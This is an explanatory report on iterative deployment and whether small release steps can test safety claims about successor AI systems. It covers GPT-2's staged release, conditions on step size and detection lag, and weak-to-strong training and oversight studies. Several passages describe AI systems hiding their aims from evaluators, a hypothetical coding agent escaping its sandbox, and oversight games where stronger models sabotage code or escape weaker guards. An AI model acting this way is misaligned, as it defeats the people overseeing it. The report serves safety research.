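# Iterative deployment as a way to test safety claims about successor AI systems in small steps

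## What is iterative deployment, and what is it meant to show about the next system?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems and using the lessons from each one to make the next one safer. The strategy is most closely associated with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In his anniversary essay *Ten years* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it one of the company's best decisions and wrote that it had become the industry standard.

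A developer wants to know that its next system will be safe, but every test so far ran on weaker systems. Watching a model that lacks the skill to break out of a locked-down computer is a poor way to learn whether a more skilled one would try. Testing the new system once it exists helps only in part, because by then the developer has trained it and its staff may already be using it. Iterative deployment is meant to reduce this problem by releasing systems that each go only slightly beyond the last. What the developer learned from one system should then mostly apply to the next, and real use will soon show where it doesn't.

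### The basic terms

A *successor* is the next, more capable system in a series. The developer often builds it with the current system's help. A *step* is the difference in capability between the two systems.

A *safety claim* is a statement about how a system will behave, or what harm it can do, under stated conditions, and it must be specific enough that someone could show it to be false. "In ordinary chat use, the new model will produce banned content less often than the present one" meets this standard, while "Our next model will be safe" is too vague. OpenAI has begun to make forecasts of roughly this kind, using a method it announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the method takes anonymized conversations that people had with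 the previous model, keeps the opening of each, and has the candidate model write the next reply. The share of bad replies serves as a forecast, which is then checked against the model's behavior after release. The Decoder reported that in tests on GPT-5 models, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92 percent of the time. That is a good record, but for a modest kind of claim. The conversations come from people who were using the old model, and a successor that people trust with a week of unsupervised work will run into situations that no old conversation contains.

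Deployments differ in how widely the model is available. In a *public release*, anyone can use the model through a service the developer runs or by downloading the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A *limited release* goes to chosen partners or trusted users, or confines the model to a restricted setting. *Internal deployment* is the developer's own use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. OpenAI now has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

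The width of a release matters because it affects how much of a mistake the developer can undo. A company can switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights once they are out. In 2022, Stability AI first offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

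### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full one. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed this to concern about people using such models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The company called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to revisit it in six months.

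By May, OpenAI had a plan for the experiment called *staged release*, in which a developer publishes a family of models gradually, from small to large, and gives people time after each stage to examine the models and assess the effects. That month it published a 355-million-parameter version and gave the larger ones to partners in AI and security research. It published the 774-million version in August. Its post for that stage reported a Cornell study in which 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious, and that malicious use of the 774-million model or a finding by a partner could still change its plan to publish the largest.

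OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 partly because readers found its output only slightly more credible than that of the next smaller model. They had given the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72, and the full model 6.91. The first doubling in size raised the score by 0.65 points and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

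This is a small example of the small-step argument, and the size of the step was actually measured. It is a weaker test of claims about successors than it looks. The full model had existed since February, and the Cornell researchers scored its output directly, so OpenAI never had to use a small model to draw conclusions about one that nobody had built. OpenAI also never said in advance which result would stop the release. In August it had estimated that a working detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. In November its own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. OpenAI said this was too low for the detector to work alone, but released the model.

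OpenAI had decent reasons for that. By August, more than five groups had told it that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had since released larger language models, so holding back would have offered little protection. But if no particular finding can change a release plan, the plan works more as a schedule than as a test.

### From one model family to systems that do not exist yet

Four years later, OpenAI was applying the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that what seems right in theory often plays out strangely in practice, and that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong. OpenAI therefore wanted to keep deploying less powerful versions of the technology to minimize "one shot to get it right" situations. It would learn through a tight feedback loop,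 observing each deployment and correcting problems before the next. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment, such as empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits, but it did not say how it would recognize that point.

Iterative deployment depends on the premise that AI progress is *continuous*, which OpenAI set out in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). On this view, the first AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Progress is continuous in the sense that capability rises smoothly with computation, data and research effort, though the rise can be fast. Google DeepMind bases its safety planning on a similar assumption. OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI as a *discontinuous* moment, when systems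 would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were so, all a developer could do is practice for the moment by treating current systems with far more caution than their apparent power calls for, and OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example.

Even if progress is continuous, lessons from one system may not carry over to the next, because capability might grow smoothly while the behavior that matters for safety changes abruptly. OpenAI allowed for something like this on the same page, where it warned against assuming that current training methods produce aligned systems by default. It called insights from earlier models or from different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If that is right, a good result on today's model should raise confidence in a claim about its successor, but somebody still has to check the successor. The warning was immediately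 relevant because OpenAI was then adopting a new way of training, which produced models that reason in written steps before they answer, and lessons from earlier models count for less when the training method changes.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised the same issue in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one to the next.

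### Three purposes in one sentence

OpenAI's 2025 page gives three reasons for iterative deployment: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. These goals are easy to confuse, but they call for different kinds of release, and evidence that one is being met is often no evidence about the others.

A developer can learn a lot about a model's safety by closely monitoring how a few hundred employees use it. But society adapts only to what people outside the company can see, and it needs time between releases. Spreading the benefits favors releasing widely and soon. These purposes can also conflict, because when a developer learns from public use, the public is exposed to whatever goes wrong. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts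 may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully dealt with them.

OpenAI's emphasis has varied. In *Ten years* Altman described the strategy almost wholly in social terms, as a way for people to form intuitions and for society and the technology to develop together. That may well have worked, but years of getting used to chatbots have not shown the public whether the next model will stay within its instructions. The rest of this report is about whether deployment can test safety claims about a successor. It covers adaptation and benefits only where they change what a developer can learn.

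### The quarrel over GPT-2

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, praised most of the 2025 page but objected strongly to its account of GPT-2. As Nolan reported, he held that the model's launch was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for the caution. Brundage added that none of that caution rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

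The documents from 2019 mostly support his account. The February announcement lists fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing as dangers, and its case for withholding the model doesn't depend on AGI arriving suddenly. The purpose that OpenAI gave for staged release in May could serve as a definition of iterative deployment today. But his account is a little too simple, since OpenAI withheld the model in February without announcing any stages and moved to staged release three months later, a change that MIT Technology Review noted at the time. OpenAI also seems to have softened the wording on its page. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a harsher and presumably earlier version, which called the caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems.

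The lack of misuse is weaker evidence than it seems about whether the caution was warranted. For most of those nine months the public had only the smaller models, and little misuse would be expected whether the worry was baseless or the delay worked. The decision should be judged by what OpenAI knew in February 2019, when it had a new kind of text generator and little idea what people would do with it. Delaying for a few months was a way to find out without giving up much.

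Brundage's main concern was the burden of proof. He feared a standard under which people who raise concerns need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" and the company otherwise keeps shipping. If the GPT-2 rollout is a model case of iterative deployment, then the strategy includes holding a system back under uncertainty and widening access as evidence arrives. If the rollout was an error that the strategy corrected, then the default is to release a system unless somebody can show the danger. This matters greatly for a successor, because the most worrying failures may be ones that weaker systems were not capable of, and nobody will have evidence of those beforehand. The company would hold back a successor with an untested safety claim under the first reading but release it under the second.

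### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI has restated its position several times in 2026 and has conceded part of the history. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect, but now credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He thus accepted Brundage's point about where the strategy came from but rejected his point about the caution. OpenAI, the main advocate of learning by deployment, also accepts that the approach has limits. Altman added that iterative deployment was not meant as the company's only safety strategy, and that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. The company had already written, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align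 and control them.

In July 2026, OpenAI published the restatement that bears most directly on safety claims, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. It describes limited internal use of a model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for long periods. Staff saw kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so a developer also needs close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back deployment.

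OpenAI presented the episode as support for iterative deployment, and it is, because the process caught a problem without any public release. But the episode equally shows that a safety claim based on the old tests would have been false, and that OpenAI found this out only after people had started using the model.

By autumn, the emphasis had shifted toward showing safety first. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped for voluntary slowdowns. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI asked for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI also called for limits on superintelligence in *People must remain in control of the future*, with proof of safeguards before each capability threshold. These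 positions, at least on paper, put the burden of proof much closer to where Brundage wanted it.

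## How can a chain of small steps test a claim about a system that does not exist yet?

A developer that must prove its safeguards before crossing a capability threshold needs some reason to trust its predictions about the system beyond it. It can get one by working in small steps, each time predicting how the next system will behave, then building that system and checking the prediction. Over several rounds, the developer learns how accurate its predictions tend to be. That record is much of the evidence it has for its latest prediction, which nobody can check yet.

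### The cycle

Each round starts with a claim about the successor. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) advises developers to define the system and its setting first, then break down the vague assurance that it won't cause a catastrophe into specific claims, such as that the system's weights won't leave the server. The developer then builds the successor and checks the claim, first in tests and then in use. If the claim was false, the developer works out what was wrong with the training, the safeguards or the tests, corrects it, and makes a claim about the next system.

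Suppose a company's coding agent has never escaped its locked-down computer in 10,000 tasks. The company predicts that the successor, which can work unsupervised for two hours instead of one, won't escape either. Once staff start using the successor, it escapes four times, each time through a tool that the older agent could not operate. The company closes that route and adds tests for it. When it makes its next prediction, it allows for the possibility that earlier results won't hold once an agent can use new tools. The first prediction was wrong, but the step was a useful test because the company noticed the escapes and could still respond to them.

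Use matters here because developers can miss capabilities in their own models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety planning, points out that a model's users together are likely to find a capability the company missed.

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a loop of this kind, called Bumpers. The developer tests and corrects a system repeatedly until it appears well aligned. If the system keeps failing in the same ways, the developer changes its plans. The developer continues monitoring after the rollout and returns to an earlier stage if strong warning signs appear. The approach relies on the hypothesis that a fairly small number of rounds will probably be enough to reach a point where no warning signs remain. Iterative deployment links many of these single-system loops, so it also requires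 the lessons from one loop to hold in the next.

Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, defends the chain of small steps in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Barak pictures a sequence of models M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub> and so on, with no clear point at which one becomes superintelligent. He argues that developers who have dealt with problems A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>n</sub> only have to extend what they learned to A<sub>n+1</sub>, rather than go straight from stopping a chatbot from giving out a drug recipe to stopping an AI from taking over the world. If alignment is going badly, Barak expects developers to see progressively larger failures well before one that kills everybody. Small steps alone don't guarantee this, because failures could stay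 hidden even if progress were perfectly smooth.

### The five conditions

The cycle works only if each step is small, the developer can see and correct failures, and what the developer learns applies to the next system. It also works only if the developer has the time and willingness to act when a check fails.

The size of a step is a prediction, and a step can turn out too large if that prediction is wrong. This happened with Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and that the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The test revealed the designers' error, but only by causing a disaster.

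Shah and colleagues accept sudden gains in capability on three conditions. A model must not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one jump, the sudden gains must be rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each must affect only a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses limit the harm. The third condition is less reassuring if the narrow skill is hiding mistakes from the people who check for them.

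Failures can also stay invisible for ordinary reasons. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make their software fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers still have the same problems. Wentworth argues that training a model on human ratings similarly favors mistakes that the raters systematically overlook. Wentworth's example of a harm that went unnoticed because it was slow is leaded gasoline. It made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test would have revealed the damage, which appeared only after decades of large-scale use.

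An AI system might also conceal a failure deliberately. A reply to Barak's post supposes that AIs with hidden aims can reliably avoid detection above some capability level X, and that a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Developers could then study such systems only below X, but their methods would have to work up to Y. Just below X, they could not tell whether a fix had removed the hidden aims or made the AI slightly better at hiding them. Barak agreed that this is among the harder things to study but still expected useful insights from current and upcoming models. Someone who had worked with Barak on a paper about such behavior was less hopeful, and expected the rate of observed misbehavior to fall to zero and look like progress. If that happens, developers who stop iterating once the warning signs disappear will stop too early.

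People can sometimes see a failure but not correct it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses Viking 1, a NASA lander, as an example of a machine that no technician can reach. The lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade seriously. Its controllers could only send it instructions from Earth, and when they lost that link they could fix nothing more. A company that has published a model's weights is in a similar position to those controllers if it later finds a flaw in the weights.

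France built the fortifications of the Maginot Line along its border after the First World War, but its planners expected the Germans to advance more slowly than they did, and their own side to mobilize faster. France had learned something from the previous war, but not enough. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued that the dispute over AI should likewise be about whether developers will learn enough from weaker systems, since nobody seriously denies that they will learn something. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, gives the moon landing as a case where people did learn enough to get something complex right the first time, because they had practiced in settings that were less dangerous but similar enough.

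Barak doubts that an alignment technique would work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips, which is roughly what happens in the book's story. A commenter replied that techniques often look good under light optimization and then break under heavier optimization. Barak accepted that things can get worse with scale but thought developers would be able to see it happening. His answer to doubts about whether lessons carry over therefore depends on failures being visible. If developers can't see failures along the chain, they probably can't count on its lessons carrying over either.

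A correct warning helps only if people act on it. According to another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, at least two people had independently worked out, in classified reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions that led to the 1986 explosion. The technical fix seemed too expensive for the risk, so operators were instructed in their manuals to avoid those conditions. To do so, they needed a figure that the control system did not display and that had to be calculated on a computer in another building. One of Barak's critics complained that AI developers already see growing failures and only patch them one by one. Barak did not rule out a bad ending in which people "had many shots and missed them all".

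Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, wrote down a similar set of conditions as an informal proof. The proposal is to give an AI the main goal of being shut down, and to keep it in a box weak enough that any worrying capability would let it out to press the off switch. Let *c* be any dangerous combination of capabilities. Conitzer assumes that:

- some lower combination *a* is enough to get out of the box;
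- people will at some point try a system *b* that lies between *a* and *c*, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger;
- this system will in fact leave the box at once and press the switch;
- people will then stop building stronger systems.

So nobody ever builds *c*, because the work would have stopped at *b*. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong, and offers the proof mainly to show how hard it is to make such a scheme foolproof. The assumption about *b* rules out large sudden jumps, so that people get what Conitzer calls "fair warning". In Conitzer's scheme the work stops at the first alarm, so the lessons never have to carry over to another system. Iterative deployment needs even more to go right, because a developer that means to fix the problem and carry on needs the fix to work on the next system too.

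### Step size, margin and detection lag

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described the dispute as a problem in control theory, in which a system drifts off course faster than its controller can correct it. A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how this can happen even when every step is small.

Suppose a safety method stops working at some unknown level of capability, and this breaking point is equally likely to lie anywhere within the next step. Four quantities matter:

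- *s* is the size of the step.
- *v* is the rate at which capability grows per month.
- *d* is the *detection lag*, the time between a failure first occurring and the developer understanding it and acting on it.
- *m* is the *margin*, which is how far capability can pass the breaking point before the resulting failure becomes uncorrectable.

The successor sits at the top of the step, so it overshoots the breaking point by somewhere between 0 and *s*. While the developer is still finding out, capability grows by a further *vd*. In the worst case, then, capability ends up *s* + *vd* past the breaking point, and if *s* + *vd* is no more than *m*, the failure is always correctable. If *vd* alone is more than *m*, the failure is never correctable. In between, the developer can correct it only if the overshoot is at most *m* − *vd*. Since every overshoot from 0 to *s* is equally likely, the chance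 of an uncorrectable failure is

1 − (*m* − *vd*)/*s*.

Take a step of 5 units, a margin of 10 and a detection lag of 3 months.

| Growth per month (*v*) | Growth during the lag (*vd*) | Margin left for the overshoot (*m* − *vd*) | Chance of an uncorrectable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 12 | none | 100% |

The steps are the same size in every row, and only the pace changes. The risk of failure is zero until growth passes about 1.7 units a month, then rises until failure is certain at about 3.3, roughly twice that pace.

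Smaller steps help only when the pace is moderate. At *v* = 2, cutting the step from 5 to 4 makes the failure always correctable again. At *v* = 4, no step is small enough, because capability grows by 12 during the lag, which uses up the whole margin even if the successor barely passes the breaking point. The developer would have to cut the lag from 3 months to 1.25 or slow down.

The pace also determines how many systems the developer builds before it understands the first failure. At *v* = 1, a new system arrives every five months, which leaves time to finish a three-month investigation. At *v* = 2, one arrives every two and a half months, so the developer builds another system with the same method before it learns that the method is faulty.

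One remedy is to stop building until the evaluation is complete, as Conitzer's proof assumes people will. There is then no growth during the lag, so the step only has to be smaller than the margin. But the developer doesn't know during the lag whether anything has gone wrong, so it would have to pause after every step, even a harmless one, for as long as the slowest serious failure takes to appear. Its competitors would also have to pause if their systems would run into the same failure.

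Continuity makes the size of a step more predictable, but it does not limit *v*. Shah and colleagues think automated research could leave people very little time to react, and they plan to have AI systems take on more of the safety work, which would shorten *d*.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most serious limitation is that nobody knows *m*, the size of the margin. A developer would find out where the margin ends by passing it, which is too late. There is also no agreed unit for measuring it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, and they concede that neither has an agreed scale. They add that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, while an unchanging one may already be unsafe. So a developer cannot calculate a risk by putting its own figures into the formula, but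 it can still use the formula to see that a faster pace calls for faster detection, a wider margin or both. Shah and colleagues similarly conclude that the less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins have to be, until adequate protection becomes prohibitively expensive.

The detection lag won't stay fixed at three months either. The commenter who raised control theory noted that vapor built up in the Mars Observer spacecraft for 11 months while no sensor detected a problem. Measured lags for AI failures vary too, and they could grow with capability if stronger systems are better at hiding what they do. In that case, *v* and *d* would rise together, which would be worse than the table suggests.

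The calculation also assumes that releasing the current system does not affect the next one. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes one way it can. If a developer trains a new model on material that users of the old model selected, those users' choices act as a hidden reward, which the developer neither designed nor fully understands. This reward may conflict with the safety training, so deployment could change the breaking point it is supposed to reveal.

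The percentages apply only to a step that contains a breaking point. They don't cover how likely a given step is to contain one, or how the risk accumulates over many steps.

### What a passed check establishes

When a claim passes its check, the developer learns only that it held for this system under the conditions of the test. Nuclear, defense and automotive companies have long worked with a similar limit in their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) explains that such an argument applies to operation in a given context.

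Even within that context, a pass leaves some room for failure. If a developer watches 3,000 independent tasks and sees no failure, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That result applies only to similar tasks done by the same model, and only to failures the developer would have recognized. A successor that does a million tasks a day could stay below that rate and still fail hundreds of times a day.

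A pass gives the developer even less information about where the method will break. It shows that the breaking point lies above the current system, but not how far above. A run of passes is better evidence, because a method that has worked for several steps of a certain size can reasonably be expected to work for another similar step. There is much less reason to expect it to work for a step that is larger or of a different kind.

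*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026) argues that safety research works as a normal science for current systems, where researchers can experiment and get feedback, but not for superintelligent ones, where they can't. This is a fair objection to any claim that extrapolates directly from today's models to superintelligence. A chain of small steps replaces that claim with a series of claims, each about the next system, that researchers can check once that system exists, though the newest claim is always unchecked.

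A chain of passed checks is also hard to interpret, because either good methods or weak tests could explain it. One of Barak's critics pointed out that evaluations catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others, so each generation of models may appear better aligned while the kinds of misalignment that nobody can test for get worse. A developer can guard against this by planting known faults in some models and seeing whether its checks find them. If they do, a pass on the real system is stronger evidence that it lacks faults, at least ones that resemble those planted.

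## Are many small steps safer than one large one?

Splitting a large step into several small ones makes each easier to check, but it also gives the developer more chances to miss something. Whether the total risk goes up or down depends on how fast the risk of a single step falls as the step shrinks.

### The arithmetic of splitting a step

Suppose a step of size *s* has a chance *as*<sup>*k*</sup> of containing a failure that the developer doesn't notice. Here *a* sets the general level of risk, and *k* describes how strongly the risk depends on the size of the step. The developer has to cover a fixed range *R* and does it in *n* equal steps, each of size *R*/*n*. As long as the individual risks are small they roughly add up, so the total is

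*n* × *a*(*R*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup> = *aR*<sup>*k*</sup> × *n*<sup>1 − *k*</sup>.

The risk of covering the whole range in one step is *aR*<sup>*k*</sup>. Splitting the range into *n* steps multiplies that risk by *n*<sup>1 − *k*</sup>, so small steps reduce the total risk only if *k* is above 1. The table shows the effect of replacing one step that has a 20 percent risk with ten small ones.

| *k* | Risk of each small step | Chance of at least one unnoticed failure in ten steps |
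|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 48% |
| 0 | 20% | 89% |

For some failures, there is good reason to expect *k* to be above 1. If a safety method breaks at an unknown point in the range, a step half the size is half as likely to contain that point, which gives a *k* of 1. If the developer is also more likely to catch the failure when the system has only just passed that point, *k* is higher.

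Other risks come with every release, whatever its size. A tester can misread a result, or a deadline can cut a review short, and for risks like these *k* is close to 0. Small changes can also be harder to detect. About 300 tests of each model will usually reveal a rise in the rate of bad actions from 1 percent to 5 percent, but detecting a rise from 1 percent to 1.1 percent takes about 160,000 tests of each. A developer that compares every model only with its immediate predecessor could therefore approve a long series of slight deteriorations. It should also compare each model with an older one.

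A real step probably carries both kinds of risk. Suppose the size-dependent risk has a *k* of 2 and is 20 percent for a single step across the whole range, and each release adds a fixed 0.2 percent. The total risk is then about 20 percent for one large step, about 4 percent for ten steps, and about 20 percent again for a hundred steps, nearly all of it from the fixed part. Nobody has measured *k* for an AI developer, so a company can't use these figures to decide how often to release. But they suggest that it should make its routine checks very reliable before it relies on very frequent releases.

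The formula also treats all failures as equally bad. A failure on a small step may do less damage, and if so, a developer could sensibly accept a few more failures.

### When errors pass from one system to the next

If twenty independent steps are each 99 percent reliable, all of them succeed only about 82 percent of the time, because 0.99<sup>20</sup> is about 0.82. With 69 steps, the chance falls to about half. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> as the general upper limit on the chance of any error in a chain of *n* steps, each with an error rate of at most *ε*. The chance reaches that limit when the steps are independent.

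Steps between AI systems are unlikely to be independent. The same company builds the systems with similar methods and runs similar tests on them, so a blind spot in the tests affects every system. This dependence can make it more likely that every step succeeds. If each of twenty steps had a 99 percent chance of success and all the risk came from one shared assumption, the steps would succeed or fail together, and all twenty would succeed 99 percent of the time. But passing twenty checks would then be hardly better evidence of safety than passing one.

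Inherited errors are more worrying. A developer may train a successor on text its predecessor wrote, or let the predecessor grade the successor's answers, and either could pass on a flaw. If each new system has a 1 percent chance of introducing a flaw, the twentieth would have a 99 percent chance of being sound when flaws are never inherited, but only an 82 percent chance when they always are.

A human check from outside the chain can stop one system's flaws from passing to the next. Suppose each step still adds a new flaw 1 percent of the time, but people also find and repair some share of the inherited flaws.

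| Share of inherited flaws repaired at each step | Chance that the 20th system is sound | Chance that the 100th system is sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 37% |
| 10% | 92% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

Even a poor check makes a large difference over a long chain, because reviewers who miss a flaw at one step may still catch it at a later one. But the table assumes that reviewers stay equally good at finding flaws as the systems get stronger, and that no flaw causes irreparable harm before someone finds it.

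The check also needs to detect problems that the chain can't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines this in terms of the knowledge that two models don't share. A supervisor with 70 percent accuracy can sometimes raise a student's accuracy from 60 to 75 percent if the two are right about different things. A human or model reviewer with the same blind spots as the system under review can add much less.

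### Training through intermediate models

Researchers have tested small steps directly by having weak models train stronger ones, with and without models of intermediate size in between. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the performance gap the larger model recovered, from 0 percent if it did no better than the small model to 100 percent if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

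The chained version put two intermediate model sizes between the weakest and the strongest, and each model labeled the training data for the next. Chaining clearly helped on chess puzzles, especially for the largest models. With direct training, students stopped improving as the gap between supervisor and student widened, while the chained students kept improving. On standard language tasks, chaining brought only small gains in preliminary tests. It brought none when the models had to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to how companies align their models.

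Burns and colleagues had a plausible explanation. On chess, direct training recovered a smaller share of a wide gap than of a narrow one, so it made sense to cross several narrow gaps. On the other tasks, the share stayed about level or rose as the gap widened, so a chain had little to improve. Chess behaved roughly like a risk with *k* above 1. The models were from the GPT-4 family and are now of historical interest, but a developer can still measure how the recovered share changes with the width of the gap before deciding that smaller steps will help.

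In the same experiments, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them, so a small step could pass on more of a supervisor's errors than a large one.

Two studies from 2026 repeated the comparison with newer models and got different results. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) returned to chess puzzles, using models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. A plain chain barely helped. The largest model solved 39.1 percent of the puzzles when taught through the chain, compared with 38.1 percent when the smallest model taught it directly. They then added a filter, a small network that used the teacher's internal activity to estimate whether its chosen move was right, and trained students only on the moves the filter rated highest. With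 the filter, the largest model reached 48.2 percent through the chain and 44.1 percent directly, and the chain's advantage was greater for larger students.

The filter had learned from puzzles with known solutions, so it brought in information from outside the chain, much as a human check would. This is encouraging, but chess is an easy case because a computer can verify the answers. The filter became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied it to a different kind of task. A developer also has no set of known answers for checking whether a new model has the right aims.

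In mathematics, a chain of small steps did slightly worse than a single large one. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) had each student model write its own solutions while a teacher model scored them piece by piece. They used reinforcement learning to teach mathematics only to the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters, and then passed the skill up to larger models. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 76.8 percent of the test questions correctly after the full chain of intermediate sizes, compared with 77.7 percent when it learned directly from the smallest model. The difference is small, but all eight chains they ran scored below direct teaching, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones.

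The intermediate teachers were better at mathematics. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 53.0 percent, compared with 39.8 percent for the smallest model, yet it produced the weaker student. Bao and colleagues suggest that each handover may narrow what the next model inherits from the original expert. If something similar happens with safety training, a model could do well on its own tests and still be a poor source of good behavior for its successor.

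They also found that when a student's real accuracy began to fall late in training, the scores its teacher gave it kept rising. Only a separate test with known answers revealed the decline. A developer that relied on the predecessor's judgment alone would have seen steady progress.

All of these experiments measured how much skill survives the handovers, not safety. Bao and colleagues caution that this kind of training may amplify a teacher's biases and unsafe habits even while accuracy improves.

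### Weaker systems guarding stronger ones

Unlike the models in those experiments, the stronger models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) try to fool their supervisors. In each contest, a weaker model acts as the guard against a stronger one. If the guard wins, the stronger model becomes the guard in the next contest, against a still stronger opponent. The chain succeeds only if every guard wins, so its chance of success is the product of each guard's chance of winning.

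They had language models play four such games and rated their play on the Elo scale used in chess. A 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about 10 times out of 11. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then calculated how well a chain would do if the final opponent were 400 points above the first guard, using the best number of steps for each game.

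| Game | The guard's task | Chance of success at a 400-point gap | Best number of steps as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Rises |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% | Rises to two, then falls back to one |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% | Rises |

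Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The best chain therefore did not do well in any of the games at this gap, and the chances of success fell further against stronger opponents.

The best number of steps differs between games because greater ability doesn't always help the same side more. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, it helps guards more than their opponents, so it helps to bring in stronger guards along the way. In Backdoor Code, the saboteurs benefit more. At high levels of ability, the guard is therefore at a disadvantage even against an equally able saboteur, and it will probably lose each extra contest.

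Steps can be too small even in a game that favors the guard, because the guard will occasionally lose to an opponent no stronger than itself, and each additional step repeats that risk. Engels and colleagues calculated that when a game strongly favors the guard and both sides gain equally from ability, the best number of steps is roughly one per 174 points of the total gap, however wide that gap is.

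Let *b* be the small chance that such a guard loses to an equal. For a 400-point gap, their model gives a total risk of about 10*b* for one step, 6.3*b* for two and 12.6*b* for ten, so ten steps are riskier than one. Splitting helps much more with a 2,000-point gap. If *b* is one in a million, a single step across that gap fails about 9 percent of the time, while twelve steps together fail about 0.003 percent of the time.

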